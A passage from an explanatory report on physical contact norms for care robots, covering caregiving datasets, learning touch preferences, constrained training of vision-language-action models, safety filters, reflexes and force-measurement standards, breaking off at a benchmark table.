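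One reason for the gap is that operators make mistakes while practising with a robot, and mistakes that only break cups in other tasks could injure patients. Another is that recordings of real care are sensitive personal data.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRoboCare*, avoided both problems by recording 21 occupational therapists instead of robots. The therapists performed 15 everyday care tasks on mannequins, so the recordings contain no patient data, as *CRAB-H* (2026) points out. According to AWS's *OpenRoboCare Multi-Modal Expert Demonstration Dataset for Robot-Assisted Caregiving*, the dataset has 315 sessions totaling 19.8 hours, with readings from 44 touch sensors. The sessions average less than four minutes. A robot could learn from them where a therapist supports an elbow. But mannequins don't flinch, refuse or have sore shoulders, and a therapist may well press harder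 on plastic than on thin skin.

Data on force and touch are growing quickly, again mostly from handling objects. *HapTile* (2026) contains 1,726 demonstrations of 38 tasks, such as folding, wiping and inserting a peg, with both video and tactile readings. In *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), people wearing gloves that recorded touch and motion gave 1,000 demonstrations for each of five tasks, compared with 150 from a remotely controlled robot. The model learned to predict upcoming touch readings as well as actions. This could help with a cardigan, because a sleeve that slides freely and one that has caught on a thumb can look the same on camera but feel different. But predicting touch would still not show how much pull the father finds acceptable.

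Robots also don't always use the force data they have. One of the collections behind *VLA-Δ* includes force readings, but the researchers did not give them to the model that chooses the actions. Most recordings cover only contact at the robot's hand. Madan, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *TACTIC* that little data exists on contact along the whole arm, which a robot needs to reach across someone's body or roll them over. They used a life-size manikin to test their own method for rolling someone over.

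### What a push means

When someone pushes a robot's arm, most robots treat the push as a disturbance, giving way and then returning to the planned path once the person lets go. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue that people usually push because the robot is doing the task wrong, so it should learn from the push and change the rest of its movement.

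They assume that the person judges a movement by a weighted sum of features, such as the robot's speed and its distance from the table. The robot can measure the features but doesn't know the weights. After a push, it works out the path that the person seems to want and updates its estimate of the weights:

θ_new = θ_old + α[Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path)]

Here θ is the list of weights, Φ is the list of feature values for a path, and α sets how much the robot learns from one push. Suppose the father pushes the robot's hand away from his neck. With both features on a scale from 0 to 1, the push raises clearance from 0.2 to 0.6 but also happens to lower speed from 0.5 to 0.4. If α = 1, the weight on clearance rises by 0.4 and the weight on speed falls by 0.1. The robot correctly infers that he wants more room, but it also infers that he wants it to move more slowly, which may be wrong.

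To reduce such unintended learning, the researchers also tried a rule that updates only the feature that changed most. Twelve people tested both versions with a robot arm carrying a cup. Updating one feature at a time worked better when both the cup's tilt and its height above the table needed correcting. When only the height was wrong, it made the tilt more accurate but the height less accurate.

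In an earlier test, ten people spent less effort and time correcting a robot that learned from their pushes. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for a robot that gave way and then returned to its path. They did not find the learning robot any more predictable, which would matter more if it were touching them. The researchers had chosen the "correct" movement and shown it to the participants, so the experiment tested whether people can convey a given goal by pushing, but not whether a robot can discover people's own preferences.

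People often need several pushes to show a robot what they want. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li and Canberk, 2021) reports that users conveyed their goals best when the robot interpreted the pushes together instead of one by one.

A robot carrying a cup can safely interpret a push as "do it differently". If the robot is holding someone's arm, the same push may mean "let go of me", which no set of weights can represent. A robot that treated the father's refusal as a correction to its route would move its hand a few centimetres and carry on. A robot holding someone should therefore treat a push first as a withdrawal of permission, let go, and ask what was wrong. It can update its weights after the person answers.

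Not pushing the robot's hand away is even harder to interpret than pushing it. A person who leaves the hand where it is may be content, asleep, too weak to push it away or too polite to do so.

### PrioriTouch, step by step

In *PrioriTouch*, Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025) developed a way to learn preferences about touch itself. In their bed bath example, a robot arm reaching across someone to wipe their far arm may lean on their stomach and shoulder at the same time, and easing the pressure on one can increase it on the other.

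The robot starts with a comfort threshold in newtons for each part of the body. It measures contact with touch sensors along its arm, and the person tells it if something is uncomfortable. The software turns "my stomach hurts a bit" into a body part and one of four changes (a large or small decrease or increase), then updates the threshold for the stomach.

The researchers compared this kind of feedback with asking for a change in newtons. Ten of 11 participants preferred to describe what they felt, and they found it significantly less demanding. This is unsurprising, since few people know how a given number of newtons feels.

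The robot also has to decide what matters most when it can't satisfy every threshold and still follow its path. With seven body parts and the path itself, there are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 40,320 possible orders of priority, far too many to try. PrioriTouch uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that looks at the situation, picks an option and learns only from the result of that option. For each candidate x, it calculates

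score(x) = expected reward(x) + α × uncertainty(x)

so an option can win because it has worked well or because the robot knows little about it. The algorithm fills first place with the highest-scoring objective, then scores the remaining ones for second place, and so on. An order earns more reward if it gives priority to the body part that the person complained about, and less if any force exceeds its threshold.

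A controller then enforces the order as a strict hierarchy. It pursues each objective only through movements that don't interfere with the objectives above it. If the force on the stomach comes first and the wiping path second, the arm may move towards the dirt only in ways that leave that force unchanged. If no such movement exists, the wiping stops.

Trying new priority orders on a person could hurt them, because putting one body part first may suddenly increase the force on another. After a complaint, the robot therefore moves to a safe position and tries different orders in a simulation of itself and the person. It returns when it has found one that works. These pauses averaged 52 seconds and shortened to about 30 as the robot's estimates improved. Thirty seconds is a long wait for someone half-washed in a cold room, but it is probably better than having the robot test the orders on them.

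In simulated bed baths, the method exceeded the simulated people's thresholds significantly less often than a fixed order or one that always put the worst violation first. But these simulated people complained according to rules that the researchers had written, so the result shows only that the algorithm can find preferences of the kind it assumes.

Eight people without visible mobility problems then took part in a real trial. They lay still while the robot wiped ground coffee off an arm and a leg, using PrioriTouch in some runs and the worst-violation-first method in others. Seven preferred PrioriTouch. If all eight had chosen at random, there would have been about a 3.5% chance of at least seven picking it.

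| Average rating, out of 5 | Worst violation first | PrioriTouch |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 2.53 | 3.06 |
| Safety | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| Comfort | 4.65 | 4.82 |

The two methods differed most in how well the robot cleaned. Participants rated both near the top of the scale for comfort and safety, so neither could score much higher than the other. They may have preferred PrioriTouch mainly because it removed more coffee. The ratings can't confirm this, because each one covers a whole run and doesn't show which contact participants had in mind.

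### Seven newtons where nobody should touch

Madan and colleagues based the starting thresholds partly on a survey of 98 adults aged 32 to 77, half of whom reported a disability. Participants looked at a sketch of a soft, human-shaped home robot and marked on a body outline with 37 regions where they would be comfortable with its touch. They answered separately for functional help, emergencies and sympathy. They chose the arms and hands most often, and the back for heavier support. Few chose the buttocks or genitals.

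To get a threshold for each body part, the researchers combined these answers with pain limits from volunteer studies:

f_max = 0.7 × pain limit × relative acceptance

A region's relative acceptance is the number of times people chose it, divided by the number of times they chose the most popular region. With a pain limit of 100 newtons and a relative acceptance of 10%, the threshold is 0.7 × 100 × 0.1 = 7 newtons. With the same pain limit, the threshold for the most popular region would be 70 newtons.

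The formula uses the number of people who accept a touch to set how hard the robot may touch everyone. If 80 participants chose the forearm and eight chose another region, that region gets 10% of the forearm's count. Those eight might be happy with a firm touch there, while many of the other 90 might want none, so a limit of 7 newtons suits neither group.

Seven newtons is also almost three times the average force Cody used to wipe people's forearms, which was 2.4 newtons. PrioriTouch counts only the force above the threshold as a violation, so a robot that rested its arm on someone's groin at 6 newtons would score as well on this measure as one that didn't touch them there.

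A graded preference can be traded against other goals. The father would like less pressure on his forearm, but he might accept slightly more to get dressed sooner. If he has prohibited touching his neck, however, no amount of saved time justifies it. A prohibition can still have exceptions for specific situations, such as catching him when he falls. The survey can't distinguish prohibitions from graded preferences, because a region that someone left blank could mean "never" or "I'd rather not".

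There are practical reasons to allow a small force. A robot reaching across a bed may graze a hip by accident, and with a threshold of zero, a brief fluctuation in a touch sensor's reading could stop the bath. The thresholds are also only starting points, and the person can lower them by complaining.

A developer can plan for accidents without permitting touch that a person has refused. The robot first needs a yes or no from the person for each region of the body and each purpose, and it looks up a comfort threshold only after a yes. After a no, it plans paths that avoid the region. If it touches the region anyway, it moves away at once and records a violation, however light the contact. A separate limit can cap the force of such accidents.

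### Training a VLA to break fewer rules

Developers can also build limits into a VLA's training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from the results. The model earns a reward for completing its task and incurs a cost when it does something unsafe. Training looks for

the highest average reward J_r, provided that the average cost J_c is at most b

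In practice, the training maximises J_r − λ(J_c − b), where the weight λ sets how strongly unsafe behaviour is penalised. This weight rises while J_c, the measure of unsafe behaviour, is above the limit b and falls when it is below.

The robot learned to find and pick up objects in simulated homes. Training penalized it for getting stuck in corners, hitting things it had seen earlier, damaging fragile items, knocking down precariously placed objects and touching dangerous equipment. None of these five hazards involves a person. The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, an earlier method that trains only for task success.

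| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Average cost, FLaRe | Average cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Total cost fell by about 84%, and the robot succeeded slightly more often. The same method could in principle teach a robot contact norms if the simulation included people and a cost for touching them wrongly.

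A limit on average cost would suit graded preferences better than prohibitions, because it allows occasional violations. If the limit b is 0.1, a robot that touches a forbidden region once in every ten dressings is within it. Zhang and colleagues set their limit at 20% of FLaRe's cost, which is a sensible target for scraping furniture but not for touching a person's groin. Tightening the limit to 10% in the object-finding task cut the cost from 1.9 to 1.2, but success fell from 86.5% to 82.2%.

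*VLSA* (2025) similarly criticizes such training for treating safety as a soft objective, with no explicit way to enforce a boundary while the robot is running. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) changes the training itself. A second model estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its current situation. If so, the VLA learns only to do its task, and otherwise it learns only to get back to safety. Across five test environments, this lowered the penalty for safety violations by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA, and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. The second model can be wrong, so the method reduces violations but doesn't guarantee safety. A survey by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, finds only limited evidence so far for safety that developers build into a robot's policy, and weak formal support for long tasks with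 a lot of contact.

### Breaking the norm to find it

A robot that learns contact norms by trial violates some of them in the process, and more accurate algorithms don't solve this problem. It might learn that the father hates having his neck touched only by touching it. Pushes, complaints and low ratings all tend to arrive after the unwelcome contact has begun. The survey's 37 regions and three purposes make 111 combinations, and a robot that tried each of them once would commit many small wrongs.

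A robot can start cautiously, with a very light touch, and press harder only when the person asks. This works well for force, because a first attempt that is too light usually does little harm, except when the robot is holding up an arm or a whole person. It doesn't work for prohibitions, because even a light touch on a forbidden part of the body breaks the norm.

Another option is to use simulation. PrioriTouch tests its priorities in simulation, and *SafeDojo* (2026) trains VLAs inside a model that predicts video of what would happen next, so the collisions aren't real. A simulation can show that easing the load on the stomach will increase the pressure on the shoulder, but it can account for the father's dislike of having his shoulder touched only if someone has already included that information.

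Asking first is the best way to find prohibitions. Before the first dressing, the father could mark a body outline like the one in the survey, once for each purpose, and the robot would treat every blank region as forbidden. His answers may be less reliable about force. Madan and colleagues warn that what people say they prefer can differ from what is comfortable during real contact, and that it changes with posture, clothing and tiredness. The robot can therefore ask where it may touch, then learn by trial how much force to use in the regions he has allowed.

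A robot that tries a firmer grip without asking is experimenting on the person it holds. If it first asks, "May I hold your arm a little more firmly?" and the person agrees, the grip may still turn out to be uncomfortable, but the person has permitted the attempt.

The robot should also need better evidence to relax a limit than to tighten it. A flinch, a push or a complaint is enough to make it gentler, but only a clear request should let it press harder or touch somewhere new. Otherwise, a robot that took each day without a complaint as approval could grip half a newton harder each day, and after a month it would be pressing 15 newtons harder on someone who had never agreed to it. If someone can't answer questions about how they want to be touched, the robot shouldn't experiment at all, and a carer who knows them should choose the settings.

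## Enforcing contact limits while the robot moves

Once the household has settled where the robot may touch the father and how hard, the robot has to keep to those limits while it dresses him. Engineers usually enforce these limits with a safety filter, which is software that sits between the model and the motors and changes or blocks any command that would break a stated limit.

The model itself is poorly suited to enforcing contact limits. When it ran on a humanoid, Gemini Robotics On-Device planned 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, and a waking man can turn his head in much less. Proving that a large neural network will never command too hard a push is also far harder than checking the few formulas in a filter.

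The effect of a command also depends on the robot's body. Many models output only the next position of the hand, and Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) point out in *CrossSafe* that arms with different lengths and joints reach that position by different movements. One robot might reach the sleeve safely, while another's elbow hits the father in the chest on the way. They trained a single filter on four simulated two-armed robots, and it reduced collisions on a fifth that it had not been trained on. But the filter learned only to avoid collisions, not to limit the force of a permitted touch.

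### A hand approaching an arm

To build a filter, an engineer first chooses a function h(x) of the state x, which includes things like positions, speeds and measured forces. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set, and h(x) = 0 is its boundary. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy the control barrier condition

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and the positive number α sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary of the safe set. h may fall quickly when the robot is far from the boundary, but it must not fall at all when the robot is at the boundary. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays in it, as long as a permitted command always exists and the robot carries it out.

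Suppose the robot's hand approaches the father's forearm in a straight line and must stay 2 centimetres away until he agrees to be touched. If the gap is x, then h = x − 2 centimetres. A hand moving towards the arm at speed u reduces h at the rate u, so the condition becomes u ≤ αh.

Suppose α is 2 per second and the VLA's commands move the hand at 25 centimetres a second. When the gap is 22 centimetres, the filter allows up to 40 centimetres a second, so it passes the command on unchanged. At 12 centimetres it cuts the speed to 20 centimetres a second, and at 3 centimetres to 2. The hand keeps slowing down and never reaches the 2-centimetre line.

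Once he agrees, the filter has to limit force instead of distance, for example with h = F_max − F. If the controller makes the hand behave like a spring of stiffness k, moving the hand's target deeper into the arm at speed u raises the force by k × u each second. The condition is then

u ≤ α(F_max − F)/k

If the force limit is 5 newtons and the current force is 3, the target may sink at up to 2 centimetres a second when the stiffness is 200 newtons per metre, but only 2 millimetres a second when it is 2,000.

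A real arm has several joints and must obey several limits at once, so the filter solves a quadratic program to find the joint speeds closest to the commanded ones that satisfy every condition.

### The force margin

Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, express the remaining room as a fraction of the limit:

ρ = 1 − F/F_max

The margin ρ is 0.4 when the robot presses with 3 newtons and the limit is 5. It is zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Because ρ has no units, a program can compare the margin for a hand on the forearm with the margin for an elbow against the ribs, even if the two regions have different limits.

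The robot has to choose a push before it can measure the force, and its prediction may be wrong. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore propose L_α, a cautious lower estimate of the smallest margin that will occur during an action. In validation trials, the actual smallest margin should fall below L_α in at most a fraction α of cases. (This α is unrelated to the one in the barrier condition.) The robot may choose an action only if its L_α is above zero. Otherwise, it switches to a fallback that the designer has defined.

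For example, suppose the robot predicts that a push will produce 3.5 newtons, which leaves a margin of 0.3. In validation, the robot's prediction errors had a standard deviation of 1 newton, or 0.2 on the margin's scale. If the errors follow a bell curve and α is 5%, the lower estimate is 0.3 − 1.645 × 0.2 = −0.03, so the robot rejects the push. A push predicted to produce 3 newtons has a lower estimate of 0.07, so the robot is allowed to make it.

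The choice of α matters a lot when contacts are frequent. If the lower estimate is barely above zero, nearly one push in 20 may exceed the limit, so a dressing with 40 pushes could include two that do. Pagliarani and colleagues propose the method as part of a framework and report no trials of it.

The margin can't represent a forbidden region such as the father's neck, because F_max would be zero and the fraction undefined. A filter should use distance for forbidden regions and force for permitted ones.

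### Verified energy limits

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has built SARA shield, a filter that lets a fast robot arm work where it might hit someone. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes the filter, which ran about 167 times a second on their test robot.

In each cycle, the software takes the next small step of the robot's intended movement and adds a complete braking manoeuvre. It then calculates everywhere each part of the robot could be during the step and the braking, and everywhere each part of the person's body could reach at up to 1.6 metres a second. If these regions don't overlap, the robot takes the step. If they do, the software checks whether the robot could trap the body part against a table or wall, or between two of its own links. It then compares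 the robot's kinetic energy with the limit for that body part and type of contact. If the energy is too high, the robot carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed the check in an earlier cycle.

| Body part | Blunt surface (J) | Edge, body part clamped (J) | Edge, body part free to move (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Forearm | 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
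| Chest | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The test robot had an effective mass of about 4.3 kilograms in one of the collision experiments. At that mass, a blunt surface could hit a forearm at 78 centimetres a second but a face at only 23, and an edge could hit a clamped forearm at no more than 10. A care robot with a hard seam on its finger would have to move very slowly around an arm on an armrest.

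Thumm and colleagues pressed the robot against a certified measuring device that imitated five body parts, using four shapes of tool. No reading exceeded the corresponding force limit. They also replayed the recorded movements of people doing tabletop tasks and simulated the robot's response. The robot completed 92.6% of the movement it would have made without safety software, compared with 59.2% for a method that stops before any contact and 82.3% when every possible contact was treated as a clamp. A dressing robot would probably gain less from distinguishing clamping from other contact, because the father's arm is often resting on the chair or against his own body, where the robot could clamp it.

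The verification is only as reliable as the limits it uses. The forearm limit of 1.3 joules matches the 2016 bump limit of 320 newtons, converted to energy. The force and stiffness that Behrens and Zimmermann later derived from volunteers would give about 0.7 joules. The limits also mix pain with skin damage, since those for blunt surfaces come from ISO and are based on pain, while the wedge limit comes from damage tests that used dewclaws in place of human skin. As a result, a wedge-shaped tool is allowed to hit a free hand with 2 joules, four times the limit for a blunt surface.

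In an earlier method, injury-aware control, Sami Haddadin and co-authors also used injury data to find the highest safe speed for a given effective mass, and slowed the robot to that speed in every control cycle. Thumm and colleagues point out that this method assumes the person is standing still and the robot's software has the exact contact direction.

Energy limits can also be too strict. The review *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) criticises designs that keep the robot's whole kinetic energy below what the tissue can absorb, because a body part that can move away absorbs only some of that energy. With the 2016 values for a free forearm, a robot with an effective mass of 5 kilograms may approach at up to 1.34 metres a second if the designer counts only the energy that goes into the tissue, but at no more than 0.72 metres a second if the designer counts all the robot's kinetic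 energy.

An energy limit is far too lax for holding and squeezing, because a robot hand that slowly tightens its grip has almost no kinetic energy, however hard it presses. SARA shield limits the first impact and leaves the force after that to a separate reaction. In these experiments, that reaction relied on a force sensor on the arm and took up to 100 milliseconds. A robot that dresses people would need a force limit throughout.

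### Permission for one fingertip

The closest thing to a contact norm in a filter comes from *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026). An operator with a virtual-reality headset steered a Unitree G1 humanoid, which had a rigid tool on its right wrist, in front of two wall-mounted switches. The operator chose one switch as the target, and the software removed it from the list of things to avoid. The filter kept the tool 5 centimetres from the other switch and the walls.

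The filter used a step-by-step version of the barrier condition:

h_next ≥ (1 − γ)h

With γ = 0.35 and 50 cycles a second, the remaining distance to the 5-centimetre line could shrink by at most 35% per cycle. In each of 12 rounds, the operator first tried to use the target switch and then deliberately steered the tool towards the other one. The robot operated the target in 10 rounds and never touched the wrong switch. The operator attributed the other two failures to the tool's limited reach.

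In a separate simulation, Liu and colleagues allowed only the pad of the robot's right index finger to press the target button. The rest of that hand had to stay 5 millimetres away from the button and its guard. Other rules kept the finger centred as it pressed and made it withdraw straight outwards. All nine runs ended safely, but only six of nine did when the whole robot was allowed to touch the target. In the other three, the middle finger pressed on the guard with a peak force of 8 to 9 newtons.

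The same problem could easily arise in dressing. If a filter permits contact between "the robot" and "the forearm", the robot could lean its elbow on the father's forearm while its hand holds the sleeve. The permission has to specify which part of the robot may touch which part of the body. The rule about withdrawing straight outwards could also stop a hand from dragging across thin skin.

But these were experiments on switches, and the real ones had no electricity running through them. Moving the method to human bodies would require at least four changes:

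- **Tracking.** The software built its model of the switches once, from image regions that someone had selected, and then left it fixed. A filter for dressing has to update the position of every body part many times a second, even under a cardigan.
- **Shape.** The hardware filter treated switches and walls as rigid boxes. Bodies are curved and soft, and they change shape when someone bends an arm.
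- **Force.** On the real robot, the filter did not limit how hard the tool could press the target. In the simulation it limited how far the fingertip could compress, but not its force in newtons.
- **Changing permission.** The operator could choose a new target only while the system was paused. A person must be able to withdraw permission in the middle of a touch.

A wrong map would also do more harm on a person's body than on a panel. When the simulated panel turned by 5 degrees and the filter kept the old map, the finger missed the button and nothing else happened, but a hand that misses a person's forearm may land on their ribs.

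### Reflexes after contact

A reflex is a fast, pre-programmed reaction to a contact or to a limit that the robot is about to exceed. *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Škerlj and Haddadin, 2026) describes a set of reflexes built for a Franka Panda, a table-mounted research arm. The software checks forces, speeds and joint positions 1,000 times a second and can switch to a different control program in response. The switch took 0.01 milliseconds on average and never more than 0.1 milliseconds, compared with about 210 milliseconds using ros2_control, a widely used open-source framework.

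A delay of 210 milliseconds matters at close range. If a hand's target position were moving at 25 centimetres a second, it would advance about 5 centimetres in that time. If the hand were pressing against an arm that doesn't yield, this would add about 10 newtons of force on the soft setting and 105 on the stiff one.

However, the force takes longer to subside than the software takes to switch modes. In 30 trials, the arm ran into a rigid surface at 9 to 26 centimetres a second. When the force passed 15 newtons, the software switched to a mode in which the motors support only the arm's own weight. On average, the force took 122 milliseconds to subside. The first peak comes within 10 to 20 milliseconds of impact, and Škerlj and Haddadin explain that no feedback controller can reduce it. Only a lower speed, a lighter arm or softer padding can, so even a robot that reacts quickly needs a filter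 that slows it down before contact.

A care robot would need a threshold that changes with each step of the task. The 15-newton threshold is three times the suggested limit for pressing on the father's forearm, but about the force the robot needs to lift that arm.

After a reflex, Škerlj and Haddadin's robot also resumes its task when someone pushes it with more than 10 newtons. This is convenient for an engineer at a workbench, but if the father pushed the robot away, he would restart it, even though a push should count as withdrawing consent.

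### Stopping can cause harm

The simplest reflex is to freeze, but if the robot's forearm has pinned the father's hand to the armrest, locking the joints keeps the hand there. Škerlj and Haddadin warn that rigid emergency stops can leave clamping forces in place. They include four alternatives: the arm can yield in the direction of the push, retract its joints, retract its hand, or support only its own weight.

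Each alternative can cause problems during dressing. A hand that retracts while holding a sleeve pulls the father's arm with it, and an arm that supports only its own weight drops whatever it was holding up. So the reflex has to depend on what the robot is doing. If the hand is resting on the father, it can retract. If it is holding the sleeve, it should open first, and if it is supporting his arm, it should lower the arm slowly.

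Filters can also freeze a robot. In one of Liu and colleagues' rounds, the tool slipped past the edge of the box around the wrong switch, and the software could no longer calculate a valid limit. The arm stayed still for 61 seconds, until the operator ordered it back. Nothing happened to the switch, but a minute is too long to wait if the arm has trapped someone's hand.

Humanoids have a further problem because they have to balance. Most machines stop safely when someone cuts the power, but a walking humanoid falls over, possibly onto the person the power cut was meant to protect. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the "fail-passive gap". They studied it at Siemens with a Unitree G1 that carried small cubes around a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it, guarded the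 open side. When someone broke a beam, a safety controller sent a stop command by radio, and the robot's own balancing software had to bring it to a standstill.

The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop moving. With detection and communication included, Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers nearly 1.8 metres in that time. A sudden halt can tip the robot over, so braking harder is not necessarily safer. If the robot has one foot in the air, it has to put that foot down before it can stand still. Even then, it stays upright only while its sensors, motors and balancing software keep working.

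They also cut the radio link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are encouraging but still compatible with a failure rate of about one in five. No failure rate has been established for the robot's part of the chain, and certification would require one.

Agility Robotics' earlier Digit humanoid has a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down and then cuts the power, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. The company unveiled its new Digit 5 on September 15, 2026 (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*). Digit 5 monitors its surroundings for people and then moves aside, stops or sits down. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes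 a promotional video in which it drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner.

Crouching makes sense in a warehouse because a robot that is already low has less far to fall. It would not work while the robot is dressing someone, because a robot that dropped to its knees while holding the father's sleeve could pull him out of his chair or crush his feet. It would be safer for a humanoid to sit or brace itself before touching him, or for the household to use a robot on a stable wheeled base, which can stop without having to balance.

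### "If the filter is proved correct, the norm is kept"

A proof about a filter is valuable because it covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including untested ones. But it shows that the robot will follow the father's norms only if the filter has the right position for his body, its model of contact is accurate, the motors can do what the filter requires, and the safe set matches the norms.

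Of these assumptions, the one about body tracking is the weakest in a home. Thumm and colleagues measured the person's position with a motion-tracking system and assumed a known maximum error. A robot looking at a man under a blanket has no known limit on that error. A safety margin can keep the robot away from his neck, but a margin around his forearm would prevent the robot from taking hold of it.

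Their proof also assumes that the person doesn't actively move into a painful contact. But a man who wakes in fright may fling out his arm. If his arm moves at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot hand moving at 0.25 metres a second, the collision has about 55 times the energy it would have if he had stayed still.

The contact model can fail even if the tracking is perfect. Its limits may be wrong for a frail person, and it can't limit the pull of a sleeve on the father's shoulder unless it includes both the cloth and the joint.

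Actuator authority means the motors are strong and fast enough to keep the robot in the safe set. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the commanded position never came closer than 50 millimetres to the wrong switch, but the real arm lagged behind its commands and came within 49.04 millimetres of it. That error was harmless because the margin was large. A hand moving at 25 centimetres a second that can brake at only 1 metre per second squared needs about 3 centimetres to stop, so a filter that ignores braking could approve a command that ends in a collision. Two limits can also leave no permitted command, for example if the robot must keep supporting the father's arm but can only do so by pressing against his neck.

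The last assumption is the hardest to repair because not every norm can be written as a set of physical states. Norms about region, force and distance fit this form well, and an engineer can handle duration by adding a clock to the state.

Permission can also be added as a variable that the dialogue software sets, but unlike a position, it can change instantly. When the father says "stop", the safe set changes, and the robot's hand is now outside it without having moved. The barrier condition's guarantee applies only to a robot that starts inside the safe set. Liu and colleagues' filter prevents a tool that is already too close from going any closer, but doesn't move it away. The engineer therefore needs a second rule for leaving, such as "open the hand within half a second and lower his arm before moving back".

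The engineer can't infer the purpose of a touch from the robot's movements, since Cody's cleaning and comforting wipes were physically the same. The engineer can add a label such as "dressing" to the state, but the label has to come from the planning model. A proof could then show that the robot never presses harder than 5 newtons on the father's forearm while the label is "dressing" and the permission is "granted", but not that he had agreed or that the robot was touching him to dress him.

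## Testing whether a robot keeps a contact norm

Suppose the developer sets the filter to keep the robot's hand from pressing on the father's forearm with more than 5 newtons. Verification checks whether the robot keeps the stated rule, and would catch an error in the filter that sometimes let the hand press with 8 newtons. Validation checks whether the rule is the right one, and would reveal if 5 newtons hurts him even when the filter works perfectly.

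Engineers often use "validation" for both verification and validation. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object*, a protocol from a European robot-safety project, explains how to "validate" that a robot's impacts stay within limits such as ISO's. This is verification by the definitions above, because the protocol takes the limits as given.

Kim and colleagues divide the evidence for a robot's safety into formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence. A proof about the filter is a formal guarantee, but it holds only if its assumptions are true, and checking them requires testing the robot.

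### Measuring a push without a person

*ISO/PAS 5672* (ISO, 2023) sets out how to measure contact forces and pressures. The tester puts a measuring device where the body part would be. A spring in the device compresses roughly as the body part would, and a pad on top simulates soft tissue. Sensors record the force and how the pressure is distributed over the contact area.

To test for clamping, the tester fixes the device in place, but to test for a bump, the tester can either let the device move when the robot hits it or fix it and convert the reading. By the collision formula used earlier for speed limits, a robot with an effective mass of 5 kilograms hits a free 2-kilogram forearm with about 53% of the force it would exert on a fixed device.

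ISO has not replaced the first edition, published in November 2023. That edition covers professional use in industry and services. It excludes consumer and medical robots, although ISO says the methods may suit them too. It also leaves out friction and shearing, so it has no method for testing a sleeve that drags across the father's skin.

Devices built to test factory force limits can miss a gentle touch. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) uses a device that measures forces from 20 to 500 newtons, with an error of up to 3 newtons, and starts recording only when the force reaches 20 newtons. A robot could press on the father's forearm with 19 newtons, nearly four times his limit, and the device would record nothing.

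Force readings also vary. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports clamping forces of 98 newtons on average, plus or minus 44, against a limit of 140, and concludes that the robot is safe by the ISO standard. If 44 is the standard deviation and the readings follow a bell curve, about one in six would be above the limit. The researchers had put foam on the measuring device and estimate that forces would be about 20% higher without it, which would put about a third of the readings above the limit. Some of the variation comes from the device, which is sensitive to exactly where the robot hits it, but an average below the limit still doesn't show that the robot keeps to it.

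Calculating the force instead of measuring it is even riskier. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) compares calculated with measured forces for clamped contact. Under one reading of the specification, two robot arms pressed more than 100 newtons harder than calculated.

Even a precise device can give misleading readings if its spring doesn't match the stiffness of the body part it represents. DGUV warns that the spring stiffnesses in ISO/TS 15066 come from the same literature survey as its force limits, and that nobody had checked them in experiments either. Any new limits therefore require springs with updated stiffnesses. According to the collision formula, a device with the 2016 forearm stiffness reads 38% higher than one with the stiffness that Behrens and Zimmermann measured, for the same impact.

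### Tasks completed with a rule broken

A measuring device tests one chosen contact at a time. Researchers mostly use simulation to see how often a model breaks a limit over whole tasks. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored 22,500 simulated runs by 24 VLAs on tasks from two existing benchmarks, LIBERO (handling objects on a tabletop) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen work).

Fan and colleagues left the tasks unchanged and checked the recorded movements against up to eight rules. For example, a run breaks a rule if any contact reaches 200 newtons, if an object that isn't part of the task moves by 5 millimetres, or if the robot tilts something it is carrying by 15 degrees. Each rule applies only to tasks where it makes sense, so there is no tilt limit when the task is to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

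They also measure how badly each run broke the rules. For a peak force F above the limit, the severity is

(F − 200)/200, up to a ceiling of 1

so 201 newtons scores 0.005, 300 scores 0.5, and 400 or more scores 1. Each run gets the score of its worst violation, and a run without any gets zero. The table gives the average over all runs for some of the models.

| Model | Tasks | Success | Runs with no violation | Successful runs with a violation, of all runs | Average severity |
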